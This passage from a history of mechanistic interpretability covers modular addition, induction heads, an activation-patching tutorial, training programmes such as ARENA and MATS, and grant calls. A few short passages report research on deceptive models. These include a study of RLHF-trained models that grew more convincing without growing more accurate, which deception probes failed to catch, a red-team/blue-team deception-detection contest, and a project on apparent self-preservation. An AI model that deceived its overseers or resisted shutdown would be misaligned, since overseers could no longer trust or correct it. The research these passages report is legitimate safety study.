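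Their safety argument was that a dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly during training, so it was worth studying one abrupt change closely. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that the jump could be detected without interpretability, by measuring the error and testing whether the model could copy random tokens. He is right, but those measurements could not show what produced the jump, while the lesions and the altered design did show this in small models.

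### Addition on a circle

After leaving Anthropic, Nanda independently reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers start again after a fixed maximum, as on a clock face. He published the result in 2023 as *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new ones right.

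He found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, because a full turn is 360 degrees. Rotating therefore gives the remainder without a separate step.

A network doesn't store angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines, and it can combine these by multiplying activations and using the school identities

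cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

With x = 270° and y = 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866, the sine of 60°.

A mathematician will see a group here, meaning a set of operations in which doing any two in a row gives another member of the set. The turns of a clock hand by whole hours form one such group, and adding hours modulo 12 is the same group under another name. Nobody had put this structure into the network, and Nanda told The Inside View that he had not expected it. A follow-up paper he worked on moved from modular addition to groups of permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Symmetry had also turned up in the image models, where the weights feeding the curve detectors rotate along with the angle each one detects. *Zoom In* thanks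 three people for their comments on this subject.

Nanda called modular addition the example he was most confident was really there, and the prettiest. Induction heads were first found in two-layer models and then, he said, in every model he had looked at, up to 70 billion parameters. A network trained only on modular addition has no such obvious counterparts among large language models, so it supports the idea that networks can contain clean algorithms more than the idea that large ones mostly do.

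### A mathematician's account

The resemblances to physics, neuroscience and mathematics show what the work offered people trained in those subjects, but not why any particular person took it up. Nanda, who graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in about 2020, has described his own reasons at length.

Neel Nanda met the arguments about AI risk as a teenager and had many friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct careers and donations to where they do the most good. He decided that alignment mattered, but nearly took a job in finance. Instead he spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, working on theory, on fairness and robustness, and on interpretability. None of these felt like the right fit, and he then accepted an offer to work with Chris Olah, though he feared the subject would be narrow and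 tedious. He told The Inside View that his wish to continue was probably clearest when he got the modular addition result, the first research that felt like his own.

Nanda was already in AI safety, and by his account interpretability made him excited about alignment rather than persuading him to work on it. That makes him a poor example of someone who entered the field because of interpretability, but the subject may still have helped to keep him there and made him better at his job. He said he could not imagine doing anything else even if scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge, turned out to be twice as useful. This makes some sense, because someone who works twice as well in a subject half as useful does just as much good. But it is hard to judge from one's own experience whether enjoyment makes so large a difference, and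 he had tried the alternatives only briefly.

He was also drawn to this research because hardly anyone else was doing it, and he thought he could be among the best in the world at it within a year. That appeal fades as more people join. By 2023 he estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people and joked that time was running out to get in early.

The field looked emptier than it was, however. Barez and colleagues describe a large literature from 2016 to 2019 on what language models represent, and work from the 1990s that extracted step-by-step rules from small recurrent networks, much as later researchers extracted circuits from transformers. Some of what newcomers found had precedents, though those who considered only the work of Olah's group could believe they were entering an unexplored field, which was exciting.

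### The appeal to beauty

When asked on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP why he did the work, Nanda first said that it was "just really fun" and that this carried quite a lot of weight with him. He then talked about safety and the difficulty of telling an aligned system from a deceptive one.

Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* instead puts safety first. He hoped that a complete list of a model's features might one day support claims such as "a model will never lie", though he thought there was a significant chance that this would fail. The final part, "Beauty and Curiosity", argues that the beauty inside neural networks would justify the research even if safety were less pressing. He wrote that simple training produces rich structure, just as simple evolution does. He added that a field without settled methods does better if researchers follow their own tastes, including aesthetic ones, than if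 they reason backwards from safety goals.

As with robustness, someone who doesn't believe in catastrophic risk could join for this reason and never work on anything that bears on it. Taste already had some influence on what the group wanted to do. Olah admitted that some of them disliked the idea of AI systems doing the interpretability, much as many mathematicians dislike a computer proof that no person can follow. He also gave a safety reason, that people might not be able to trust one AI system to audit another, and said the group would gladly accept automation if it proved best.

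Segerie thought this part of the note read like a "poem or hymn to beauty" and offered little beyond the hope of a lucky discovery. He was also unimpressed by induction heads. He said people studied them because they were easy to study, and he compared them to regex, a simple tool for matching patterns in text.

In the comments on Segerie's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance. Galileo would have struggled to say what astronomy was for. Segerie reasonably answered that this argument would defend any research at all. The history of science is a good reason for some people to explore without a plan, but it can't show how many should, or why they should explore circuits rather than something else.

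Another commenter defended induction heads against the comparison with regex, calling them modus ponens, the rule that if A implies B and A is true, then B is true. That overstates their reliability, because modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and induction heads often do. Olsson and colleagues ran their models on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once the induction heads had formed, the models got worse at predicting "Potter". The heads predict that earlier patterns will repeat, which is why the group named them after induction. Segerie's version understates what they do, because Olsson and colleagues found that the same heads also seemed to match patterns that were only similar, and to help with more abstract tasks.

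For someone deciding whether to enter the field, the harder problem with its beauty is that the clearest results of these years came from an image classifier and from transformers with one or two layers, while the worry about catastrophic risk was mostly about very large language models. Olah acknowledged that superposition made the large-scale order the group had seen in image models much harder to find in language models, and he drew most of his examples from image models. Nanda warned against forming elegant theories from toy models without checking them against real ones, which he called "messy and ugly and cursed".

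## Problem lists, free tools and mentoring programmes, 2022 to 2024

Most of the results that drew scientists towards circuits came from small teams inside OpenAI and Anthropic. From late 2022, an outsider could produce a modest result of the same kind in a few weeks with free software and one small GPU. Neel Nanda did much to make this possible by writing the software, a beginner's guide and a long list of unsolved problems, and he later supervised some of the people who worked on them. Courses, weekend contests and a mentoring programme used much of the same material. Their records include some of the first figures on how strongly interpretability attracted newcomers.

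### A free library and one small GPU

Training a large language model costs millions of dollars, but examining a small one that somebody else has trained costs almost nothing. Beginners usually worked on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its roughly 120 million weights take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes each, so it fits easily on a gaming computer or on the free GPUs in Colab, Google's online notebook service.

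Getting at the activations was harder, because ordinary software for running language models returns the prediction and discards the intermediate results. TransformerLens, Nanda's free Python library, loads an open model, names every activation and can store them all from a single run. Users can also attach a short function to any point in the network to change an activation while the model is computing. Nanda also released toy language models with only a few layers, and a website, Neuroscope, that shows which texts most strongly activate each neuron in various open models. Beginners could browse Neuroscope without a GPU.

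An experiment on a model this small takes seconds or minutes, so a beginner can try and discard several ideas in an afternoon. In their report on a 2023 course they helped run, O'Rourke and McDougall said interpretability suited new researchers partly because of this quick feedback. They also said it needed little prior knowledge or computing power and had plenty of open problems.

### A first project: who gets the drink?

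In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Repeating part of this work, mainly with activation patching, makes a good first project because the code is public and beginners can check their answers.

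The beginner first needs a score, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before it produces probabilities. A positive score means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and each extra point multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7.

The next step is to write a corrupted version of the prompt that differs in one important way. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the sensible answer becomes "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

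Suppose the model scores 3 on the clean prompt, which is odds of about 20 to 1 for "Mary", and −1 on the corrupted prompt, or about 2.7 to 1 for "John". (These numbers are illustrative.) The beginner now runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output that the same head gave on the clean prompt. Everything after that head recomputes as usual. If the score rises to 2, the model prefers "Mary" by about 7 to 1, although the prompt in front of it points to "John". The share of the behaviour recovered is

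(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

A head that makes no difference scores 0%, and one that restores the original preference completely scores 100%.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so testing every head takes 144 short runs. This gives a grid of percentages, most of them near zero. The beginner can then look at what the few important heads attend to. Wang and colleagues' explanation involved 26 heads. Some detect that one name has occurred twice, others steer the attention of later heads away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name into the prediction.

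The percentages are easy to misread because heads can depend on one another. For example, there might be two heads, A and B, with the same clean and corrupted scores as before.

| How the model uses the heads | Only A patched | Only B patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Either one is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both are necessary | 0% | 0% | 100% |

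If both heads are necessary, a researcher who patches one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If either is enough, a researcher can make the same mistake in the opposite experiment, because the other head makes up for the one damaged in the clean run. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over part of the job when researchers disable the heads that copy the name.

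The finished explanation is also narrow. It covers the choice between "Mary" and "John" in one kind of sentence, but not how the model came to expect a name there. Still, a newcomer who gets this far has made and tested a causal claim about a real language model, which a first course in machine learning rarely involves.

### A list of problems, sorted by difficulty

After repeating a known result, a beginner needs an unanswered question. Nanda's December 2022 series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists many. It has a guide to getting started, an introduction and nine posts that each cover one area of the field.

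A reader who found it hard to see all the problems at once put them in a spreadsheet, partly so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. The public table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows, well over the number in Nanda's title. Each row has a difficulty rating from A, for beginners, to D.

| Area | Problems | Rated A |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 |
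| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 |
| Models trained on small algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 |
| Polysemantic neurons and superposition | 45 | 6 |
| Changes during training | 38 | 6 |
| Techniques, tools and automation | 59 | 10 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 |
| Features in language models | 63 | 25 |

About one problem in five is rated A. Many of these involve browsing neurons in Neuroscope, for example to find one that distinguishes the German word "die" from the Dutch one. Another A problem is to repeat the indirect-object study on a set of models from Stanford University, with a note that the code from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, needs hardly any changes. A typical B problem is to find real cases where activation patching fails because the behaviour depends on several components at once. One C problem is to work out how a language model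 adds two-digit numbers. One of the few D problems is to investigate whether the smooth improvement of large models is the sum of many small jumps, like the abrupt changes that Olsson and colleagues had found in training.

Volunteers could add their name and a date to a problem they were working on. Only 12 of the 339 rows (about 3.5%) have such an entry, which seems very few for a list that so many newcomers knew. The entries date from April 2023 to April 2024. Eight people made them, and one of them made five.

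The true figure must be higher, because the row for the Stanford models has no name on it even though an entrant in one of the weekend contests described below submitted an informal study of that question. People may also have read the list and then worked on something related. Even so, the table gives little evidence that hundreds of open problems led to hundreds of projects, and beginners seem to have needed more than a list.

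### ARENA and REMIX

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course that teaches the engineering skills used in technical AI safety. Its second round ran in London for six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023. According to O'Rourke and McDougall, it aimed to give participants at least 240 hours of study, mostly through programming exercises. The taught part had four chapters:

| Chapter | Days | Median score for well-structured material |
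|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5 | not reported |
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 8 | 9 out of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 5 or 6 out of 10 |
| Training at scale | 4 | 5 or 6 out of 10 |

Interpretability and the basic design of transformers together took up a third of the teaching days. Much of the interpretability material came from Nanda, and participants liked interpretability best. O'Rourke and McDougall thought the later chapters scored lower largely because fewer people had tested their exercises beforehand. They also wrote that interpretability owed part of its popularity among new researchers to how much teaching material programmes like ARENA had produced. If so, some of its appeal came from good exercises rather than the subject itself, and somebody could have written equally good exercises for another area of safety.

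The course seems to have helped people into the field more broadly. Of 16 participants who answered a survey question on connections, 15 said they had more valuable ones in alignment afterwards, and 12 of 16 were more confident that they suited the work. They gave these opinions at the end of an enjoyable six weeks, so the answers are likely to be generous. There were few career results early on. OpenAI hired one participant for its team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and another reached the final round for an engineering job at DeepMind. The OpenAI hire moved straight from a course heavy in interpretability to a different kind of safety work. A number of participants also left more interested in governance, which surprised the organisers.

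Redwood Research tried to turn newcomers into a research team through REMIX, a month-long programme first run in the winter of 2022–23. Participants worked in parallel on explaining different behaviours of transformers. Redwood presented the work as a promising way to reduce existential risk from advanced AI.

REMIX used causal scrubbing, which tests a whole explanation, whereas patching tests one component. A researcher first writes down which activations matter and which aspects of the input each of them depends on. The test then replaces each activation with one from a different input that should work just as well if the explanation is correct. For example, if a head only detects whether the previous token was "Neel", its output after "Neel" in one text should be replaceable with its output after "Neel" in any other. If the model predicts almost as well after all the replacements, the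 explanation passes the test.

The test is demanding. When Redwood researchers applied it to induction heads in a two-layer model, they had to refine their account four times before it recovered 86% of the model's performance. They did not expect the final account to be fully specific or fully understandable to people.

### Research in a weekend

Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research contests called hackathons, asked for less commitment. Its first interpretability hackathon took place over a weekend in November 2022. In *Join the Interpretability Research Hackathon*, the organisers invited both programmers and non-programmers, and offered starter code and prizes of up to $1,000. Entrants could take part online or in London, Aarhus or Tallinn.

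*Results from the Interpretability Hackathon* describes a winning project by Alex Foote. Researchers often guess what a neuron does from the texts that activate it most, but those texts can be long and similar. Foote wrote programs that shorten and vary each text to make the pattern easier to see. Another winner tested a technique for editing a single fact in a language model and found that the edit also affected the model's answers on related texts.

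A few weekend projects from Apart's hackathons led to online posts, which are collected in a list called *Alignment Jam*. One of them, "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", from February 2023, investigates how the model knows to write "an" before it has written the noun. Two entrants patched activations in a larger version of GPT-2, first by layer and then by neuron, and found one neuron that was crucial for predicting "an". They did not fully explain how the model looks ahead to the noun. Another contributor wrote instructions for doing this sort of research in 50 lines of code or less.

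Apart's hackathons continued, and Open Philanthropy recommended $130,050 to support four of them. Nanda took part in an April interpretability hackathon for teams of one to five, announced in *Join the AI Governance and Interpretability Hackathons*. By November 2025, Apart Research counted 45 hackathons across all subjects, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports.

These events reached people outside the field. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes one local site of a hackathon on AI safety in general, where 33 people came on the first day and 25 handed in a report. Only two of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had published any work on AI safety. It is less clear how many of the newcomers carried on. The events averaged about 110 people each, but a report written over a weekend is little evidence of what someone did in the following year.

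### The interpretability streams at MATS

Unlike problem lists and hackathons, MATS placed people with an experienced researcher for months. Each mentor leads a stream, a small group that works on the mentor's own subject. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, the programme supported 60 fellows and 15 mentors that summer. It began with four weeks of remote training, followed by eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension.

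Scholars who came for interpretability also had to study the wider field. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that everyone in the training phase completed Alignment 201, a reading course on alignment, with a discussion group. Such a course is one way for someone drawn by the technical puzzle to learn why others think AI is dangerous. The programme also wanted its scholars to develop breadth, meaning knowledge of other organisations and research agendas, and taste, meaning good judgment about which lines of research to start and when to abandon them.

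In *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023*, one scholar describes publishing a first paper under Nanda that year, and credits the mentors, two collaborators who did much of the work, and being "in the right place and at the right time". The paper is about an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes a word less likely when earlier layers are about to repeat it from the text. Wang and colleagues had already noticed heads that worked against the correct answer in the indirect-object task, and what these heads did outside that task was one of the unclaimed C problems in the public table.

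MATS grew to about 90 scholars and 40 mentors in summer 2024, when it also had at least four mentors in governance. One scholar from that group co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Others worked on the mathematics of Nanda's modular addition result. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori, working with Jason Gross, studied small networks trained to combine permutations, mostly the 120 permutations of five objects.

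They found structure that previous explanations of such networks had missed, then turned their own explanation into a mathematical proof that a given network gets at least a certain share of answers right. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations would also establish this, but the proof takes a third of the time, which is possible only if the explanation captures something real. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is a much stricter test than newcomers' projects usually face.

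Some scholars in the same cohort worked on other subjects. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied language models that training on human feedback had made more convincing but no more accurate. They found that linear probes designed to catch deliberate deception did not detect the problem.

### How strong was the pull?

A critic of the field counted 16 group projects at the end of the ARENA course in June 2023, 14 of them about interpretability. He also calculated that Apart's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons, and noted that the interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into.

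The hackathon ratio is based on small events, so one unusually popular weekend could change it considerably. Apart's hackathon on language models had 15 participants, according to *Results from the Language Model Hackathon*, and its December 2022 event on testing AI systems had 34, according to Apart Research. Attendance also measures interest rather than recruitment. Participants in the language-model hackathon reported an average increase of 12.5% in the probability that they would work in alignment, so a weekend on a subject other than interpretability could also draw people toward the field, although it drew fewer because fewer came.

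An ARENA organiser objected to the use of the course as evidence, replying that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, not to produce safety researchers or impressive results. At first the organisers did not plan to push for projects about safety. Participants chose interpretability because they had spent weeks near people doing interesting work on it, and because it was good practice. In the exit survey, some participants had become more positive about interpretability and some less, while views of technical safety research as a whole had improved more uniformly. The organiser took this as a sign that interpretability was not drawing people away from other safety work.

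This is a fair objection to treating 14 student projects as 14 careers, but it is weaker evidence that the environment was neutral. Spending weeks near interpretability researchers can lead a person to choose interpretability, and the organiser conceded that the course might have concentrated on it too much. O'Rourke and McDougall agreed that the course could be a lot more balanced, and planned to add adversarial training and scalable oversight.

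At MATS, by contrast, about a fifth of projects in summer 2023 were on mechanistic interpretability and about a third were on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do. ARENA's participants chose their projects fairly freely, so their choices show what newcomers wanted. MATS can take only as many people in a subject as its mentors can supervise, so its share of interpretability projects partly reflects whom it recruited as mentors. MATS later decided to reduce that share.

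The course organiser wrote that he had done some alignment research before he encountered interpretability, but it had made little impression on him. He had chosen interpretability "instead of a finance career", not instead of other safety research. If he is right about himself, he is close to being someone who would not have entered alignment without interpretability. He is a better example of this than Nanda, who had also considered finance but had already decided that alignment mattered. The organiser later joined Nanda's stream at MATS, so he was among the people for whom the route had worked best.

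### Newer lists and guides

In 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own spare project ideas. The team said that lists such as Nanda's had been very useful to people entering the field, but that his was more than a year and a half old and no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. It listed each idea with the name of the person who proposed it, whom readers could contact.

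Many of the new problems concerned sparse autoencoders and related methods, which had hardly featured in 2022. One was to find out whether these networks split certain features in two. A sparse autoencoder detects a feature only when the activation lies far enough along one direction. If the model represents a property on a single line, with "hot" at one end and "cold" at the other, the autoencoder needs two entries pointing opposite ways to describe it. A beginner could look for such pairs in autoencoders that others had already trained. Another proposal was to write Python code for every pattern that researchers could find in a tiny language model, then compare the code's predictions with the model's.

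In November 2024, Apart held a hackathon with the interpretability company Goodfire, whose software let entrants read sparse autoencoder features. *Apart Hackathon* (2024) used these features to try to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. Two years earlier, a beginner would more often have started with an attention head or a neuron.

Nanda rewrote his advice for beginners in September 2025. He now recommends at most a month of study, followed by two to four weeks of practice projects lasting one to five days each, and then research in sprints of one or two weeks. He advises dropping a project at the end of each sprint unless it is going very well. He still counts activation patching among the essential techniques, along with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and finding texts that activate a neuron, and he recommends ARENA's exercises for learning them. He still prefers TransformerLens for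 complex experiments on models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and suggests another library, nnsight, for larger ones.

The largest change is in what Nanda tells people to try first. He says beginners should often just talk to a model and see how it behaves before examining its internals. In one project he describes, on apparent self-preservation in advanced models, simple methods like this were enough. Nanda also recommends using AI chatbots throughout as tutors, programming assistants and critics. He warns that researchers should assume a result is false until proven otherwise, and that exciting results are the most likely to be false. In December 2025 he added a note saying that he had become pessimistic about reverse-engineering whole models and preferred more practical work.

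By mid-2026 MATS was advertising an autumn round with five tracks: empirical research, theory, technical governance, compute governance, and policy and strategy. Interpretability did not have its own track, so applicants who wanted to work on it would have to find a mentor in that area.

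## Grants for interpretability research, 2021 to 2026

A beginner could do a weekend project in interpretability with free software, but a year of research requires a salary and computing time, and a professor entering the field has to pay students. From 2021, philanthropists worried about advanced AI offered that money, and by 2025 governments and AI companies had joined them. The funders' calls for proposals are good evidence of what they wanted from interpretability, but much weaker evidence of whom the money brought into the field.

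### The 2021 request for proposals

In autumn 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research on large neural networks in four areas: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call, opened it with the risk that AI systems more capable than people might acquire bad objectives, seek power to achieve them, and leave humans with little influence over the future. Applicants had to explain how their projects would make this less likely. Open Philanthropy wanted most of each two-to-five-page proposal to describe the research itself, but warned that it would examine the explanation critically.

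A professor with no previous interest in catastrophic risk could apply for a grant, but had to follow the argument well enough to write a paragraph about it, which robustness leaderboards did not require.

Chris Olah wrote the brief for the interpretability part, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. He argued that developers can test for faults they expect, but programmers also rely on reading code to catch faults nobody thought to test for, and nobody can read a neural network that way by default. He asked for methods that translate weights into algorithms people can follow, and he preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. He also ruled out methods that assume in advance what a network computes. Much of the older research on language models fitted the brief badly because it used probes to extract grammatical information,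 and a linear probe finds only the property the researcher chose to look for.

Olah acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has roughly 2,400 times as many. He hoped somebody would completely explain one modern network, and estimated that about 30% of neurons had been explained in the closest case, the image model InceptionV1. The brief encouraged small, self-contained projects that suited beginners. Olah recommended that newcomers study a single feature or circuit, which he called "a pretty natural entry point", because they could reliably find new ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, commented that he was very excited about such work, especially on small parts of models without much worry about scale.

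### Who received the money

The call led to $14,459,002 in awards across all its categories in April 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Open Philanthropy named 24 recipients, six of them in the interpretability group. Four of the six held university posts: David Bau at Northeastern, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton and Roger Grosse at Toronto. The other two, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, were listed without an institution.

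Open Philanthropy later revised this record twice. By March 2024 it had raised the total to $15,700,072 and added Surya Ganguli of Stanford to the interpretability group. The May 2025 version on the Good Ventures website raises the total to $16,604,737 and adds Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Both revisions omit MacDiarmid, Wang and the two other people listed without an institution. Someone who read only the current list would conclude that all the interpretability money went to university academics, although a third of the original group may have been the sort of people career grants are meant for.

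Interpretability had a quarter of the names, but none of the versions shows how much money went to each heading.

Most of the university recipients already had a research record in the subject. Belinkov, for instance, wrote his 2018 doctoral thesis on the internal representations of networks for machine translation and speech recognition. Grants to such researchers may have steered their work towards alignment, and probably paid for students who were new to it, but those students' names don't appear in the grant records. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's work on large language models, so in his case the call led to longer support for an established group.

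### Money for changing fields

Grants that let a person change careers are smaller and harder to trace. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and often supports individuals, paid Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards nine months of tuition on a master's course at Stanford from September 2023. Bau's second grant was nearly fourteen times as large. Mukobi worked on technical questions in AI governance, not interpretability, and the fund chose him partly because he had already done difficult alignment research. Since he was already working in safety, even a career grant does not necessarily bring in someone who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

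Saphra and Wiegreffe name this fund, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy as charities that together distributed millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They don't say how much each gave or to whom.

Open Philanthropy also paid for newcomers indirectly, through mentoring programmes. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* credits graduates of MATS and three similar programmes with contributions to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control. This indirect funding was probably the larger source of money for people changing fields, but the programmes cover many subjects, so a grant to one of them can't be counted as a grant for interpretability.

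FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme that distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers. It considers only people nominated by established experts, so talented researchers from other fields who know nobody in AI safety cannot apply. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley to explain the decisions of systems that play chess and Go better than any human.

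Companies have also begun to fund doctoral students. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) reports that Mace AI is supporting one University of Virginia student's work on interpretability, explainability, safety and trustworthiness.

### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

By its next large call, Open Philanthropy was much less willing to fund understanding for its own sake. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 areas of technical safety research, seven of them under "model transparency". The funder marked eight areas as favourites, but only one of them was in model transparency, the use of interpretability for realistic tasks. It explained that real applications had so far been limited and that interpretability had seldom outperformed black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It also wanted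 new ways of finding features, to reduce the field's dependence on sparse autoencoders.

Olah had welcomed a careful explanation of a few neurons in his brief, whether or not it had a use. A newcomer who simply liked working out how networks function would have found it easier to write a proposal in 2021. But Open Philanthropy invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and offered support ranging from credits for using commercial models to seed money for new organisations. The funder has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on its *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas.

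In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, sought interpretability methods for a single problem, detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour. It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Any tool had to outperform methods that don't use the model's weights.

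In a hypothetical example, a linear probe catches 80 of 100 deceptive answers, and a second language model that only reads the conversation catches 85 with no more false alarms. The probe would make a respectable paper, but it fails this test because the second model does better. Schmidt Sciences also excluded research on how to train sparse autoencoders unless applicants measured whether the work improved monitoring or steering. It welcomed negative results showing that ordinary retraining consistently beats methods based on interpretability.

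The definition is hard to apply because scoring a detector requires knowing what the model internally represents, which is what the detector is meant to reveal. A contest described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* may help. Red teams compete against blue teams, which must uncover deceptive behaviour without knowing about it in advance. If the red teams built the deception themselves, they would know the right answer against which to score a detector.

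Advertising for the call went well beyond the alignment forums. UC Santa Cruz's fundraising office addressed its notice, *Open call* (2026), to the university's science faculty and researchers in general, which would include biologists and chemists. Schmidt Sciences said it might invest much more if the results were good.

Schmidt Sciences also ran a broader programme, the Science of Trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million and a deadline of 17 May 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), a 2025 award from the programme gave Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models. The project might involve looking inside the models, but it isn't described as interpretability research.

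The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first awards of the Alignment Project. The fund is backed by government, companies and philanthropies, and it supports alignment research in general, not only interpretability. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60. None of the three projects it describes is mainly about interpretability. Economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will work on a training method whose results are easier to predict, and the nonprofit LawZero is building a system that reasons in readable language.

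By 2025 an economist or mathematician could get money to work on alignment directly, with the tools of their own subject, so newcomers may have had less need of interpretability as a way in. This doesn't show what such people would have done in 2021, when there were fewer alternatives.

| Funder | Opened or closed | Money | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 call | Closed 10 January 2022 | Up to $1 million per project, for up to two years | Anyone, in academia, industry or working independently |
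| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Closed 15 April 2025 | About $40 million planned for all 21 areas | Experts and people new to the topics |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Launched July 2025 | £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | First round drew applicants from 42 countries |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | Closed 26 May 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years | Universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofits worldwide |

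### Interpretability's share of the money

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts Open Philanthropy's grants by subject and counts $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of it. The other 32% went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, training programmes and other subjects, so interpretability received less than about $9 million.

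The author sorted most grants by their titles alone and expected some errors. The count also leaves out every other funder and the AI companies' research budgets, so interpretability's share of all AI safety funding could be higher than 32%.

Excluding evaluations, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Its 2025 call, at roughly $40 million, would have reversed much of that fall if the funder spent what it planned.

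### Did the money change the label?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers from the older study of language models came to call their work "mechanistic" partly because of the funding available in the newer community. They remark lightly that funders need grant recipients and that there is free pizza. They also note that students need advisors, and quote Cornell Tech professor Sasha Rush, who had noticed that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who wanted good students would therefore have had a reason to adopt the word even without applying for grants.

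The grant records partly support the financial part of the claim. Open Philanthropy asked in 2021 for work that contributes to the "mechanistic understanding" of neural networks, so academics had a reason to use the term in their applications. Two recipients later had visible connections with mechanistic interpretability. Bau helped organise the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop in 2024, two years after his first award. Belinkov brought mechanistic researchers onto a panel at the older field's main workshop in 2023.

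But both men were studying the insides of networks anyway. Belinkov's name first appears in the record after March 2024, under an award date of April 2022 that covers the whole call, so the record doesn't establish whether the grant or the panel came first. A proper test would compare the date of each academic's first "mechanistic" paper with the date of their first application, but funders don't publish applications.

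Open Philanthropy didn't insist on the word "mechanistic" either. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* reproduces the record of a $230,000 grant for "model agnostic" interpretability, which uses methods that don't depend on how a particular model is built. Later calls for proposals relied less on the term. Open Philanthropy's heading in 2025 was "model transparency", and Schmidt Sciences listed mechanistic analysis as one of several acceptable methods. If academics were choosing labels to suit funders, "mechanistic" should become less common in their papers over the next few years, and "deception" more common.

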